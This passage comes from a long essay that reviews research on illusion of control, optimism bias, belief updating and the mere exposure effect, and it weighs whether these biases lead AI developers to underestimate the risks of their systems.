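Suppose 80 of 100 patients take the drug and 80% of patients recover with or without it. Then a is 64, b is 16, c is 16 and d is 4, so Δp is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If only 20 patients take it, Δp is still zero, but the number who take the drug and recover falls from 64 to 16. People give too much weight to these patients, so they tend to think the drug works better when more patients take it. They also rate it higher when more patients recover, even though Δp is still zero.

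This could be a form of self-flattery, in which people credit their own actions with good results. To test that, Ion Yarritu, Helena Matute and Miguel Vadillo had some participants decide who got the drug while others merely watched. Each observer saw the same sequence of treatments and recoveries as one of the participants who decided. Both groups overestimated the drug's effect to a similar degree. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some participants a large supply of the drug and others a small one. How often patients received the drug influenced people's judgments more than whether they gave it themselves.

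Anything that encourages people to act more often can therefore strengthen the illusion. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which a useless drug either had side effects or had none. Participants gave the harmless version to more patients and believed more strongly that it worked. But people judge accurately when experimenters tell them to find out whether an action works and to act only about half the time, because they then see what happens when they don't act.

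Frequent good outcomes can also affect what people do next. In two experiments reported in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people who saw a light come on more often felt they had more control over it. The stronger this feeling, the longer they persisted when the rewards for continuing declined.

These findings have more support than the effect of choice, since many experiments with different stories have found the same pattern. But the review mostly describes its authors' own work, includes no multi-lab replication, and gives no pooled effect size. The evidence makes the error a plausible risk in safety work, but it isn't enough to predict how large the error would be there.

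People can have an illusion of control without having an inflated opinion of themselves. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) asked 48 people to move a hand in a circle while watching a dot on a screen. On half the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the other half it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. People claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of those where they didn't.

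People made most of their false claims of control when the replayed dot happened to move like their hand. A model based only on this resemblance accounted for 66.5% of the variation between people in how readily they claimed control. Adding a general tendency to claim control raised the figure only to 66.9%. Yon and colleagues conclude that people can experience illusions of control because they are sensitive to evidence that is sometimes misleading. Such people would benefit more from a better way to test their control than from being told to be more humble.

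### When people really do have control

In a fair lottery nobody has any control over the outcome, so anyone who misjudges their control must overestimate it. Studies of lotteries are therefore a poor guide to how people judge their control when they have some. AI developers have partial control, since they can change a model's training, restrict what it can do and decide whether to release it.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, found that people with a great deal of control underestimated it. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one of their tasks, in which clicking a mouse sometimes changed the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and were accurate when clicking always worked.

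Gino and colleagues proposed that people simply make imperfect estimates. Someone unsure how often the mouse works might give 70% weight to what they observed and 30% to a default guess of one half. If clicking works 15% of the time, that person would say

0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 50% = 25.5%

and if it works 85% of the time, the same person would say 74.5%. The first estimate is too high and the second is too low, although the person is not biased toward feeling powerful. This simple formula doesn't explain why people were accurate at 100%, but a mouse that never fails may be easy to recognise.

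The paper's data call for caution because other researchers have published evidence of falsified data in several of Francesca Gino's other papers, though she denies wrongdoing. In *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Many Co-Authors' public record of where the paper's data came from, Don Moore states that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had the raw data. Zachariah Sharek has provided no information there. Moore also reports that a preregistered direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies largely agreed with the original. That study therefore provides some evidence, but the other two still need to be replicated.

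In the game that Roy-Stang and Davies proposed, the AI obeys at least 80% of the time. If Gino and colleagues are right, participants whose AI sometimes disobeys should underestimate their control. The experiment could then find no illusion of control even if people would overestimate their control over a system that rarely obeyed. It would need conditions with much lower obedience, because the argument about AI concerns barely controllable systems.

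### A safety team with a clean record

Research on choice gives little support to the idea that developers will trust a design merely because they chose it. They may trust it more than other people do, but that may be because they already thought it was safer when they chose it.

Choosing between uncertain options can still produce overconfidence, as Klusowski et al. note in discussing work by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova. Suppose three designs each have a 10% chance of a serious failure, and a team estimates each risk independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the team always picks the design with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 7.5%. Its estimates are unbiased for each design, but it will tend to pick one whose risk it underestimated. A fresh estimate by people who played no part in the choice would correct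 this.

Causal illusions apply to a different situation, such as a company that runs the same safety test before every release and has made 40 releases without a serious incident. In the table used for the drug, a is 40 and the other three entries are zero. The company has never released a model without the test, so c / (c + d) is 0/0, Δp is undefined, and we can't tell from the record whether the test prevented anything.

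The record is strong evidence for the test only if it would have been unlikely without it. Suppose the company initially thinks the test is equally likely to prevent every serious incident or to do nothing. If 99% of untested releases would have gone well anyway, the chance of 40 clean releases in a row is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, with a useless test and 100% with a perfect one. The company should therefore raise its confidence in the test only from 50% to about 60%. The experiments on causal illusions suggest that people in its position would become more confident than that, because they run the test often and the outcome is nearly always good.

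This mistake about why things went well would not necessarily distort the team's estimate of the current risk, because the 40 clean releases are evidence about similar releases with the same test, whatever kept them safe. The mistake becomes dangerous when circumstances change. If the earlier models were too weak to cause much harm, a team that credits its test may rely on it for a model that is strong enough, and would then underestimate the new model's risk.

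The same illusion can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Someone who thinks a useless safeguard is preventing accidents must also think there would be more accidents without it. Likewise, a campaigner who issues frequent warnings and sees that disaster rarely follows could give the warnings too much credit and overestimate the danger.

A feeling of control might also affect risk estimates by making people more optimistic. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, a meta-analysis of 27 samples, found that greater perceived control is associated with greater optimism.

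### Testing AI developers directly

A direct test could give AI developers the records of 100 simulated deployments, each with a monitoring system on or off. The monitor would be on in 80 deployments for some developers and in 20 for others. In one version, 10% of deployments would end in an incident whether the monitor was on or off. In another, the monitor would cut the incident rate from 30% to 10%. The second version would show whether developers also misjudge the effect of a monitor that works.

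The developers would then estimate the chance of an incident in the next deployment with the monitor on and with it off. When the monitor does nothing, both estimates should be about 10%. A developer with a causal illusion might correctly say 10% with the monitor on but 25% with it off. If the illusion grows with frequent use, this gap should be larger among those who saw the monitor on 80 times than among those who saw it on 20 times.

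The test would need one more step to show whether the illusion leads developers to underestimate the danger. The simulation could switch to a more capable model that causes incidents in 40% of deployments, again regardless of whether the monitor is on. Developers would read a description of the new model, without seeing any of its results, and estimate its risk with the monitor on. Lower estimates from developers who had seen the monitor on more often would be evidence for the claim about AI. If the estimates did not differ, the illusion would matter for choosing safeguards but would not justify changing the developers' risk estimates.

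Outside evaluators may also be prone to the illusion of control. Matute and colleagues advise people who are personally involved to seek help from neutral observers, but the observers in the drug experiment judged no better than the participants who gave the drug. An auditor who sees only a company's clean record may overestimate the effect of a safeguard, just as the company may. Both would learn more from running the system without the safeguard in a contained setting, where a failure could do no serious harm.

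## Optimism about one's own risks

The 2018 list defines optimism bias as people's belief that they are less at risk than their peers. Psychologists use the same name for three other claims, and each needs its own evidence. A smoker wondering about lung cancer can illustrate all four.

A smoker shows comparative optimism if he thinks his risk of a disease is lower than the average smoker's. He shows absolute optimism if he puts his risk at 5% when it is 15%. If he cuts his estimate sharply when he hears that the disease is rarer than he thought, but barely raises it when he hears that it is more common, he is learning more from good news than from bad. He is engaging in wishful thinking if he gives a low figure because he wants to stay healthy.

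A person can have one kind of optimism without the others. A smoker who believes that half of all smokers get lung cancer but that his own risk is only 40% is comparatively optimistic, yet he still greatly overestimates his risk. The claim that AI developers underestimate the danger requires absolute optimism, which means believing a risk is lower than it really is. Most of the research concerns comparative optimism, which psychologists can study without knowing anyone's true risk.

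### Weinstein's question

Neil Weinstein started this research with *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. The events included owning a home, living past 80 and having a heart attack before 40. Overall, the students rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones.

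In the version that became standard, people compare themselves with the average person of their age and sex by circling a number from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). A single answer of −2 doesn't prove that someone is too optimistic, since some people do have healthier hearts than others. But everyone's risks must average out to the average risk, so Weinstein reasoned that accurate answers should average zero. If the average for a bad event is below zero, the group as a whole is too optimistic.

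FORRT's entry on *Why it won't happen to me* lists a 2020 replication by Chan and Feldman of a study that Weinstein published in 1984. The replication also found that people rated their own risk as lower than other people's (d = −0.40, 95% interval −0.59 to −0.22), but the effect was weaker than in the original. FORRT's entry on *Self–other judgments and perceived vulnerability to victimization* lists one replication of a related 1986 study on feelings of invulnerability, with a mixed outcome.

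So people do give these answers. But a replication that uses Weinstein's question repeats any fault in it, and two psychologists have argued that the question has a serious fault.

### How an unbiased group can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a paper that borrows Weinstein's title, showed that people with no bias at all can produce his result. Suppose that 5% of a population will get a disease and that everyone somehow knows who. The other 95% are at less risk than the average person, so they correctly circle a negative number, say −1. The unlucky 5% circle +3, the highest number available. The average answer is

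0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 3 = −0.80

This group counts as optimistic under Weinstein's test, although nobody in it has made a mistake. The answers would average zero only if the unlucky 5% circled +19. If the healthy people circled −3 instead, which would also be defensible, the average would fall to −2.70.

Real people don't know their fate, but many know something about it, such as whether they smoke or whether a disease runs in the family, so the same distortion occurs in a weaker form. Some direct evidence that the scale matters comes from an experiment cited in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017), in which people looked more optimistic on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

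Small samples add to the problem. In a random sample of 20 people, a disease that strikes 5% will on average strike one. But about 36% of such samples contain nobody who will get the disease, and only 26% contain two or more who will. Most small studies of a rare event are therefore more likely to look too optimistic than too pessimistic, even with an unlimited scale. Over many studies on an unlimited scale, though, the occasional sample with too many people who will get the disease would balance the rest.

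A third distortion arises because people tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose a disease strikes 5% of people but everyone thinks it strikes 10%. Everyone also takes a test that comes out positive for 80% of those who will get the disease and 20% of those who won't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells someone who starts from 10% to move to 30.8% after a positive result and 2.7% after a negative one. Because the true rate is 5%, only 23% of people test positive. The average estimate of one's own risk is therefore

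0.23 × 30.8% + 0.77 × 2.7% = 9.2%

The group's average estimate of its own risk is nearly twice the true risk, but lower than the 10% that everyone gives for the average person. A psychologist using Weinstein's method would therefore report that the group was not worried enough about the disease, when in fact it was too worried.

### Testing for optimism without the artifacts

Weinstein and three colleagues, led by James Shepperd, answered the criticism in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They distinguished absolute from comparative optimism, and optimism in individuals from optimism in groups. They argued that the criticism applies mainly to comparative optimism in groups, and that even there it weakens the evidence only to a limited extent. They are right that it applies mainly to comparative optimism in groups. If a doctor can calculate a patient's risk of heart disease,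 the doctor can check whether the patient underestimates it without using a −3 to +3 scale. Harris and colleagues accept the distinction but point out that the great majority of the research has studied comparative optimism in groups.

They also identified rare good events as a way to test between the two explanations. An optimist should think such events more likely to happen to her than to other people. But the statistical argument applies to any rare event. Most people will never marry a millionaire, so most should rate their chances as below average, which looks like pessimism because the event is good.

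Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to rate, from −5 to +5, how likely 40 events were to happen to them compared with others. Bad events averaged −0.32, which reproduces Weinstein's finding. Good events averaged −0.46, so the students also thought good things were less likely to happen to them. Weinstein had found the opposite for good events, but the ones he used were fairly common.

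| Event | Students' estimate of how many in 100 would experience it | Average rating of their own chances |
|---|---|---|
| Own their home | 72 | +1.28 |
| Starting salary above £20,000 | 53 | +0.40 |
| Starting salary above £30,000 | 26 | −0.84 |
| Starting salary above £40,000 | 13 | −1.38 |
| Injury in a road accident | 27 | +0.41 |
| Cancer of any kind | 32 | +0.34 |
| Divorce within five years of marriage | 33 | −1.25 |
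| A drinking problem | 13 | −0.88 |

The students' ratings of their own chances fell across the three salaries as the salary rose and became rarer. This is hard to reconcile with optimism, because a higher salary is presumably more welcome.

The last four rows correspond to the 2018 list's own examples of optimism bias. These students were optimistic about divorce and drinking but significantly pessimistic about cancer and road accidents. Results from one group of young British women don't establish what people in general believe, but the list presents all four examples as instances of a general tendency.

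The students' beliefs about how often each event happens explained 58% of the variation between events in their average ratings. Their beliefs about how much control people have over the event explained another 6%, and its desirability explained nothing further by itself. The role of control needn't involve an illusion. For example, a person who doesn't smoke has good reason to expect a below-average risk of lung cancer, because the average includes smokers.

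*Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, an earlier paper by Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus, reports the same pattern and explains it psychologically. People consider how unlikely a rare event is to happen to them and forget that it is just as unlikely to happen to anyone else. Unlike the purely statistical effects, that would be a real error, but hope would not be its cause. It also makes people too pessimistic about common bad events. When Harris and colleagues asked another 84 students about seven common misfortunes, the students rated their own chances as above average, by 0.46 points.

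Harris and colleagues then ran four more experiments without the comparative scale. Some people judged a risk to themselves, others judged the same risk to somebody else, and both groups saw identical information. In the first experiment, 96 students imagined a hospital where an often fatal virus had contaminated some of the beds. A grid of black and white squares showed the proportion, and each student estimated either their own chance of getting a contaminated bed or that of a student called Sarah. On average, students gave slightly higher estimates for themselves than for Sarah, whether the grid was 5%, 52% or 95% black.

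In the second, 389 Americans imagined an aircraft dropping a container of poison that would kill thousands if it landed on a city's water supply. Some were told the city was their own, and others that it was in Europe. They also judged the chance that they, or a poor student called Alex, would lose $100 in a dice game. People did not significantly underrate the danger to themselves or their own city in either story.

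These experiments are good evidence against a general tendency to skew probability estimates in one's own favour. They are less informative about how people judge their risk of a heart attack or their career prospects, because Harris and colleagues gave participants all the facts they needed. In ordinary life people decide what to read, whom to ask and when to stop looking. An optimist could search selectively, judge the results without bias, and still reach a comforting estimate.

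### Good news and bad news

People may stay optimistic about their own risks even if they often learn that those risks are higher than they thought. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) proposed in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* that this happens because people take in good news more readily than bad.

Sharot and colleagues used a belief update task, in which people estimate their chance of suffering various misfortunes, such as a robbery or a serious illness. After each estimate they see how often the misfortune happens to people like them, and later they estimate their own chance again. Suppose a woman puts her risk of robbery at 40%, learns that the average is 30%, and lowers her estimate to 31%. She has moved nine points after good news. If she had started at 20% and risen only to 24% after seeing the same average, she would have moved four points after bad news.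 The bias is the difference between the average movement after good news and after bad news. Sharot and colleagues found it in 79% of their participants.

Harris, Hahn, Punit Shah and two others challenged this finding in a 2016 paper. One of their objections is that the task can misclassify good news as bad. For example, a man might put his own risk of robbery at 10% because he lives in a quiet village, and the average risk at 40%. If he then learns that the average is 30%, the task classifies this as bad news because 30% is more than his 10%. But it is good news for him, since robbery is rarer than he thought.

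Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change he should make. In odds, his 10% is 1 to 9 and his 40% is 2 to 3, so he thinks his odds are one sixth of the average. The true average of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and one sixth of that is

3/7 × 1/6 = 1/14

which is a probability of about 6.7%. A rational man would lower his estimate from 10% to 6.7%. The task would record that he had received bad news and moved the wrong way.

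Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that such cases are too rare to matter. Two earlier studies, one by another research group, had asked people to estimate the average and classified the news as good or bad relative to their estimates. Both still found more updating after good news. Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed data from 32 people and found that these people's updates departed further from Bayes' theorem after bad news than after good.

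Shah and colleagues had a second argument, similar to the one about rare salaries. According to Garrett and Sharot, Shah and colleagues found that people learned more from bad news than from good news when the events were pleasant, which is the reverse of what an optimist would do. Garrett and Sharot attributed this result to the critics' choice of events, which were mostly uncommon and so left people more room to revise their estimates downward than upward.

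Suppose an event has a rate of 20% and people guess at random between 0 and 100. Those who guess too high are off by 40 points on average, and those who guess too low by 10. If everyone then moves halfway to the true rate, the first group moves 20 points and the second moves 5. This looks like optimism if the event is a misfortune, because the bigger movement follows good news, and like pessimism if the event is pleasant. When Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments with random guesses and the critics' rates, every one showed this false pattern. With rates centred on the middle of the scale, only about 5% showed a bias, as expected by chance.

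They then ran a new study with centred rates. In it, 142 people judged 54 everyday events, such as an argument with a relative, over the coming month. For unpleasant events, people revised their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the gap was much smaller but still significant, at 8.7 points against 7.8. This study is probably the best evidence for optimistic updating in the dispute, because it addresses the main objections and found the bias for both kinds of event.

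### Events that nobody hopes for or fears

If people revise their estimates more after good news because it is good, they should revise them equally in either direction when they don't care about the event. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested this with neutral events in three preregistered studies of 300 people in total. Participants still revised their estimates more in one direction than the other. Optimism can't explain this, so the researchers concluded that something in the task's design or analysis produces the asymmetry. They also reported that the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

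Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, disputed almost all of this. They objected that the critics had again used mostly uncommon events, had included few neutral events per person, and had left a fourth experiment with 200 people out of the pooled results. When they added it, three of four supplementary analyses showed no significant bias, but with p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fourth analysis showed a clearly significant bias. These results give little support to the claim that there is no bias.

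Garrett and Sharot's own study of 100 people, which they did not preregister, used events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Their main tests found no asymmetry in how much people changed their estimates. On the same data, two other analyses found that people changed their estimates significantly more when an event turned out to be more common than they had thought, and a third found a significant effect in the opposite direction, as Burton and colleagues had. Garrett and Sharot regard some of these methods as flawed, and they may be right. But it is hard to accept their conclusion that there is no bias for neutral events without also accepting the critics' point that the answer depends heavily on the analysis.

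Other research suggests that people update optimistically in some circumstances but not in others. A 2023 study of group membership, *Asymmetrical Update of Beliefs About Future Outcomes is Driven by Outcome Valence*, notes that in both the original task and the corrected versions, people learn more from good news about their personal future than from bad news. But Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, found the bias in 58 people tested outside the pandemic and saw it fade in 65 people tested during it. The two groups were different people, so the pandemic may not be the only difference between them. Karnick, Bauer and Capron (2024), in *Negative Mood and Optimism Bias*, found no unrealistic optimism in students in a negative mood.

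Results also vary with the subject matter. *Belief updating*, an experiment on financial decisions, found no asymmetry. The economists Batmanov and Grigoryeva call the evidence mixed even for news that bears on people's self-image.

Climate change is a better comparison with AI because it threatens everybody. In the first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, good and bad news did not differ significantly in how much they influenced the beliefs of 109 people (d = −0.13, 95% interval −0.31 to 0.06). Good news had more influence on 43% of them and bad news on 48%. The difference in influence also did not predict how much people did for the environment. The paper's title reports an optimistic bias that predicts low pro-environmental behaviour over time, so this null result is not the paper's overall conclusion. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a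 bias about one's own illnesses and accidents extends to a danger that everyone shares.

No multi-lab replication has tested the belief update task. One is especially needed because the results depend so much on the choice of events and analysis.

### Wishful thinking with money at stake

Wishful thinking is the simplest of the four claims to test, because an experimenter can hold the evidence constant and change only what people want. Harris and colleagues did this with real money in the last two of their five experiments. On the University College London campus, an experimenter put six counters in a bag, one of them red. Some people received £5, which they would lose if they drew the red counter at least once in four draws, replacing the counter after each draw. They estimated their chance of drawing the red counter. Others estimated this chance for another player, or for a game with no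 money involved.

The true probability of drawing red at least once is

1 − (5/6)⁴ = 51.8%

In the first of these experiments, with 200 people, the average estimate of the chance of red was 45.7% when red meant losing £5 and 37.2% when it meant nothing. People underestimated the chance in both cases, but by more when they had nothing to lose, so optimism can't be the reason. If anything, the prospect of a loss made red seem more likely.

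Whether the £5 was the participant's own made no difference, but this comparison has a weakness. Many people tried to hand the money back after winning, and those playing for themselves said a red counter would affect them no more than those judging someone else's game did. Harris and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 240 new people and made it clearer to participants when the £5 was their own. This time people rated their own chance of losing higher than another player's, and the general effect of having money at stake disappeared. In both experiments, the data were about ten times as likely if there was no optimism as if there was some.

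The severity effect is the tendency to judge a terrible outcome more likely than a mild one. In an earlier experiment, people saw a picture of an orchard with some bad apples. They thought a farmer's daughter was more likely to pick a bad apple if the bad ones were deadly than if they were sour, even though the proportion was the same. The effect also appeared in stories about a poison container and a dice game. It is the opposite of wishful thinking, but it did not recur in the final experiment, so it is an unsafe basis for claiming that people exaggerate the risk of extinction.

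An older theory held that strong feelings make both good and bad outcomes seem more likely. The evidence for this theory is also poor. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* lists one attempt to replicate the main study behind it, and that attempt failed.

Five pounds is trivial compared with a career or a share in an AI company, so the experiments can't rule out wishful thinking when people want something badly. But they do shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a strong interest in success is enough to bias how a developer interprets the evidence. Selective searching is the more plausible worry. For example, a team might repeat the safety tests that went badly and accept the ones that went well.

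### Easy and hard tasks

Developers might also overrate their skill. People often rate themselves above average, but Kruger (1999) reported that they do this for easy things and rate themselves below average at hard ones. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, replicated this finding in a preregistered study of 756 Americans. They also had people read either an easy or a difficult version of the same ability, and the easy version produced the above-average effect.

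The explanation may be similar to the one for rare events. Someone who finds a task hard thinks about their own difficulties and forgets that other people have them too. The finding therefore doesn't predict that AI developers will be overconfident in general. A team might rate itself below its rivals if it thinks making an AI system safe is very difficult, and above them if it thinks the work is routine engineering. To know the direction of the bias, someone would have to ask developers how hard they think the problem is.

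### The meta-analyses behind the 2018 list

*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, the published version of the 2018 list, cites two meta-analyses for optimism bias. Neither measures how strong the bias is or whether it replicates.

The first is Cynthia Klein and Marie Helweg-Larsen's *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, the 2002 review that examined what goes along with optimism and linked it to a feeling of control. Harris and Hahn's argument implies that unbiased people would also show this link. Someone can have good reasons to expect a below-average risk only if people's risks differ, and they differ more when people can do something about them.

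The second is a 2007 meta-analysis by Noel Brewer and colleagues on whether people who think they are more likely to fall ill are more likely to get vaccinated. It suggests that people's risk estimates matter for their behaviour, but it doesn't show that those estimates are too low.

The list also cites Sharot and colleagues' 2007 neurological account of optimism. Brain activity can help explain a bias, but psychologists have to establish from people's judgments that the bias exists. Chan and Feldman's replication, which came out after the list was drafted, would have been better support than any of the three sources. It confirms comparative optimism as Weinstein measured it but does not resolve Harris and Hahn's objection.

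### "Our company is safer than theirs"

The 2018 list treats extinction as one more personal danger that developers would discount, but Weinstein's question doesn't work for extinction. Everyone has the same chance of dying in a human extinction, so anyone asked how their chance compares with the average person's should answer that it is no different. Studies in which people compare themselves with their peers therefore can't show that developers underestimate the probability of extinction, which would be an absolute error rather than a comparative one.

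The list also suggests that developers might expect their system to harm some people but never themselves. That would be comparative optimism about a disaster smaller than extinction. It would apply to extinction only if the developer wrongly believed that the disaster would stay small, and the studies of heart attacks and divorce didn't measure such beliefs. In the closest experiment, which involved a poison container, people's estimates for their own city were not significantly lower than those for a foreign city.

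Comparative optimism fits the list's other suggestion, that developers might think their own system is safer than other people's. Companies differ in their precautions, staff can compare them, and each company's staff have a reason to prefer to believe their own system is safer. But "safer than average" is a poor test of this bias. If four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 6% chance, the average is 2%, and staff at four of the five companies are right to say their risk is below average.

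Asking employees to rank the five companies by safety would be better. If the staff of all five put their own company first, at least four groups are wrong. This still wouldn't show that working somewhere makes people overrate it. Some people join a company because they already think it is the safest, much as the people who chose a box in the prize experiments already had a hunch about it.

A survey could also test whether developers learn more from good news than from bad. Staff would predict how often their own model and a rival's would fail a set of safety tests, see the true failure rates, and then make predictions for a new set of tests. Optimistic updating would appear as larger changes in their predictions after better-than-expected results than after worse-than-expected ones. If it appeared only for their own model, loyalty would be a likelier cause than a general tendency to learn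 more from good news. The tests' failure rates would need to be spread evenly around 50%, or the study would repeat the mistake the two camps have been arguing about.

Proof that every company overrates its own safety would still not show that developers underestimate the overall danger. Suppose the staff of each of five companies think their own system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and each rival's has a 4% chance. If the risks are independent, they should put the chance of at least one catastrophe at

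1 − 0.98 × 0.96⁴ = 16.8%

If every system is equally dangerous, all five groups are wrong about how their own system compares with the others. If the true risk is 4% per system, the staff have underestimated the risk from their own system, and the total risk is 18.5%. If it is 2% per system, they have overestimated the risk from everyone else's, and the total is 9.6%.

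## Mere exposure and familiarity

Staff may also favour their own company's system simply because they see it every day, which is the mere exposure effect from the 2018 list. The effect would make developers think a familiar system is safe to release only if seeing it often made them like it more, and liking it more lowered their estimate of the danger. Nearly all the research concerns the first step, from exposure to liking.

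### Turkish words and yearbook photographs

Zajonc (1968) named the effect in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*. He called exposure "mere" when a person only perceives the thing, without a reward or punishment that would also affect how they feel about it.

In one experiment, Zajonc tested 72 people on 12 seven-letter words that he passed off as Turkish adjectives. The participants thought the study was about pronouncing foreign words. Each person saw two of the words 25 times, two 10 times, two five times, two twice, two once and two not at all. Each showing lasted about two seconds, and the person repeated the word aloud. Afterwards, participants guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was on a scale from 0 to 6. All 12 words got a better average rating from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. If exposure made no difference,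 the chance of that would be 1 in 4,096.

Practice makes a word easier to say, and people may prefer words they can pronounce. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, and found the effect for 11 of the 12 characters. In both experiments he had asked people about meaning, so to measure liking, he showed students photographs of men from another university's yearbook and asked how much they might like each man. Students rated nine of the 12 men higher after more exposures.

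The ratings of words and characters rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 10 had as much effect as going from 10 to 100 would. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. For someone who has already met a word 1,000 times, ten more exposures add

log₁₀(1,010) − log₁₀(1,000) ≈ 0.004

compared with 1 for going from 1 exposure to 10. By the same rule, a developer who has read thousands of a model's answers would hardly like it any better after another month. Most of the increase would have come in the first few days.

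Zajonc suspected that people are wary of new things and relax when nothing bad happens. To test this, he measured changes in people's skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while they looked at supposedly Turkish words. Their reaction to a word shrank with repeated showings and levelled off after seven or eight. Of his findings, this comes closest to showing a feeling of safety, but the words were harmless, so relaxing was not a mistake.

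### Liking rises, then falls

In 1989, Robert Bornstein pooled 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which corresponds to a d of about 0.54. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a familiar item is higher than a randomly chosen rating of an unfamiliar one about 65% of the time. The average is not corrected for publication bias, because the regression methods researchers now use for that came later. If a multi-lab test found an effect about half as large, as has often happened with other effects, d would be about 0.27 and the 65% would fall to about 58%.

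Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, looked at how liking changes as exposures accumulate. They analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U, in which liking rises at first and later declines. The simplest curve of this kind is

liking = a + bn − cn²

where n is the number of exposures. Liking peaks when n is b/(2c). If b were 0.06 and c were 0.001, for example, it would peak at 30 exposures and be back where it started at 60. Montoya and colleagues found such curves for things people see but not for things they hear. Their abstract gives no estimate corrected for publication bias, so the missing correction in Bornstein's review remains a problem.

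If a developer's liking for a system followed either a logarithmic curve or an inverted U, its growth would slow over time, and on the inverted U it would eventually fall. Both curves come mainly from brief exposures to simple items, so applying either to a year's work on an AI model would be guesswork.

Nobody appears to have run a multi-lab replication of the mere exposure effect, which was not among the 13 effects in Many Labs 1. Although it is a textbook finding with well over a hundred published experiments, it therefore has some of the weakest direct evidence of the five biases.

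### Faces and invented brands

The most direct challenge to the mere exposure effect comes from Jason Chow and colleagues, who hoped to use it to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of the staff beforehand. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes the team's four experiments, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 neutral faces, some more often than others, and identified each person's gender to show that they were paying attention. After a break of five to ten minutes, they rated how much they would like the person in each of 48 photographs, half of them new.

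Chow and colleagues found that repetition did not increase liking in either age group, and they reported substantial evidence against an effect in every experiment. Both age groups preferred the younger faces, so the ratings were sensitive enough to detect at least one preference. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be more reluctant to say they like or dislike a person because of their face than to say whether they like a song. If so, the null result may not extend to other kinds of items. But Zajonc's own test of liking also used faces, so the result counts against part of the original evidence.

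Results for words and brands are more favourable. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for three experiments, the third preregistered. People saw made-up words or food brands for one second at a time, up to 12 times each, and then completed three indirect measures of preference. In one, people sorted words by pressing keys, and those who preferred the familiar word would sort faster when it shared a key with words such as "peace" and "success". Exposure affected preferences on two of the three measures. The effects were more robust when people had seen the items relatively few times, which fits a curve where liking soon levels off or falls as exposure increases.

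Mere exposure effects were more robust when people accurately remembered how often they had seen each item. Some earlier theorists had expected the opposite, because they thought people who noticed the repetition would discount it. Developers know how familiar they are with their own system, but these results make it harder to assume that this awareness protects them from the effect.

These experiments are large, but one team ran them all on a single website. Together with Chow's null result, they suggest that mere exposure can affect how people feel about unfamiliar things, depending on the kind of thing.

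### Standing out from the rest

Psychologists have usually attributed the mere exposure effect to fading wariness, as Zajonc did, or to fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that neither explanation is enough. On their account, repetition makes an item stand out from the others, so the effect depends on how often people see it relative to them.

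Mrkva and Van Boven first compared older experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to +3, those characters' average rating was 0.77 when others in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These figures come from different experiments, so something else may have caused the gap. Mrkva and Van Boven therefore ran an experiment that varied both absolute and relative exposure. People gave higher ratings to items they had seen nine times when they had seen the other items less often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.

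Repetition also made people's evaluations more extreme. Suppose it moves each rating a fifth further from zero and then adds 0.3. Someone who starts at +1 moves to 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, and someone who starts at −2 moves to −2.4 + 0.3 = −2.1. With these invented numbers, familiarity makes a mild supporter keener and a firm critic slightly more hostile. An AI company employs people with both attitudes, and on this account seeing the same model every day might move their opinions further apart.

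The salience account also predicts a smaller effect when there is nothing to compare an item with. Bornstein's review found no significant effect in experiments where people saw only one item per presentation, but Montoya and colleagues found their inverted U for that design too. A developer who works on one model all day is in a roughly similar situation, and there is reason to doubt that their liking for it will keep growing, since the first result suggests no reliable increase and the second suggests an increase followed by a decline.

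### From liking a thing to thinking it safe

People can like motorcycles and still know they are dangerous. Some experiments have measured perceived risk directly, using hard-to-pronounce names as a proxy for unfamiliarity.

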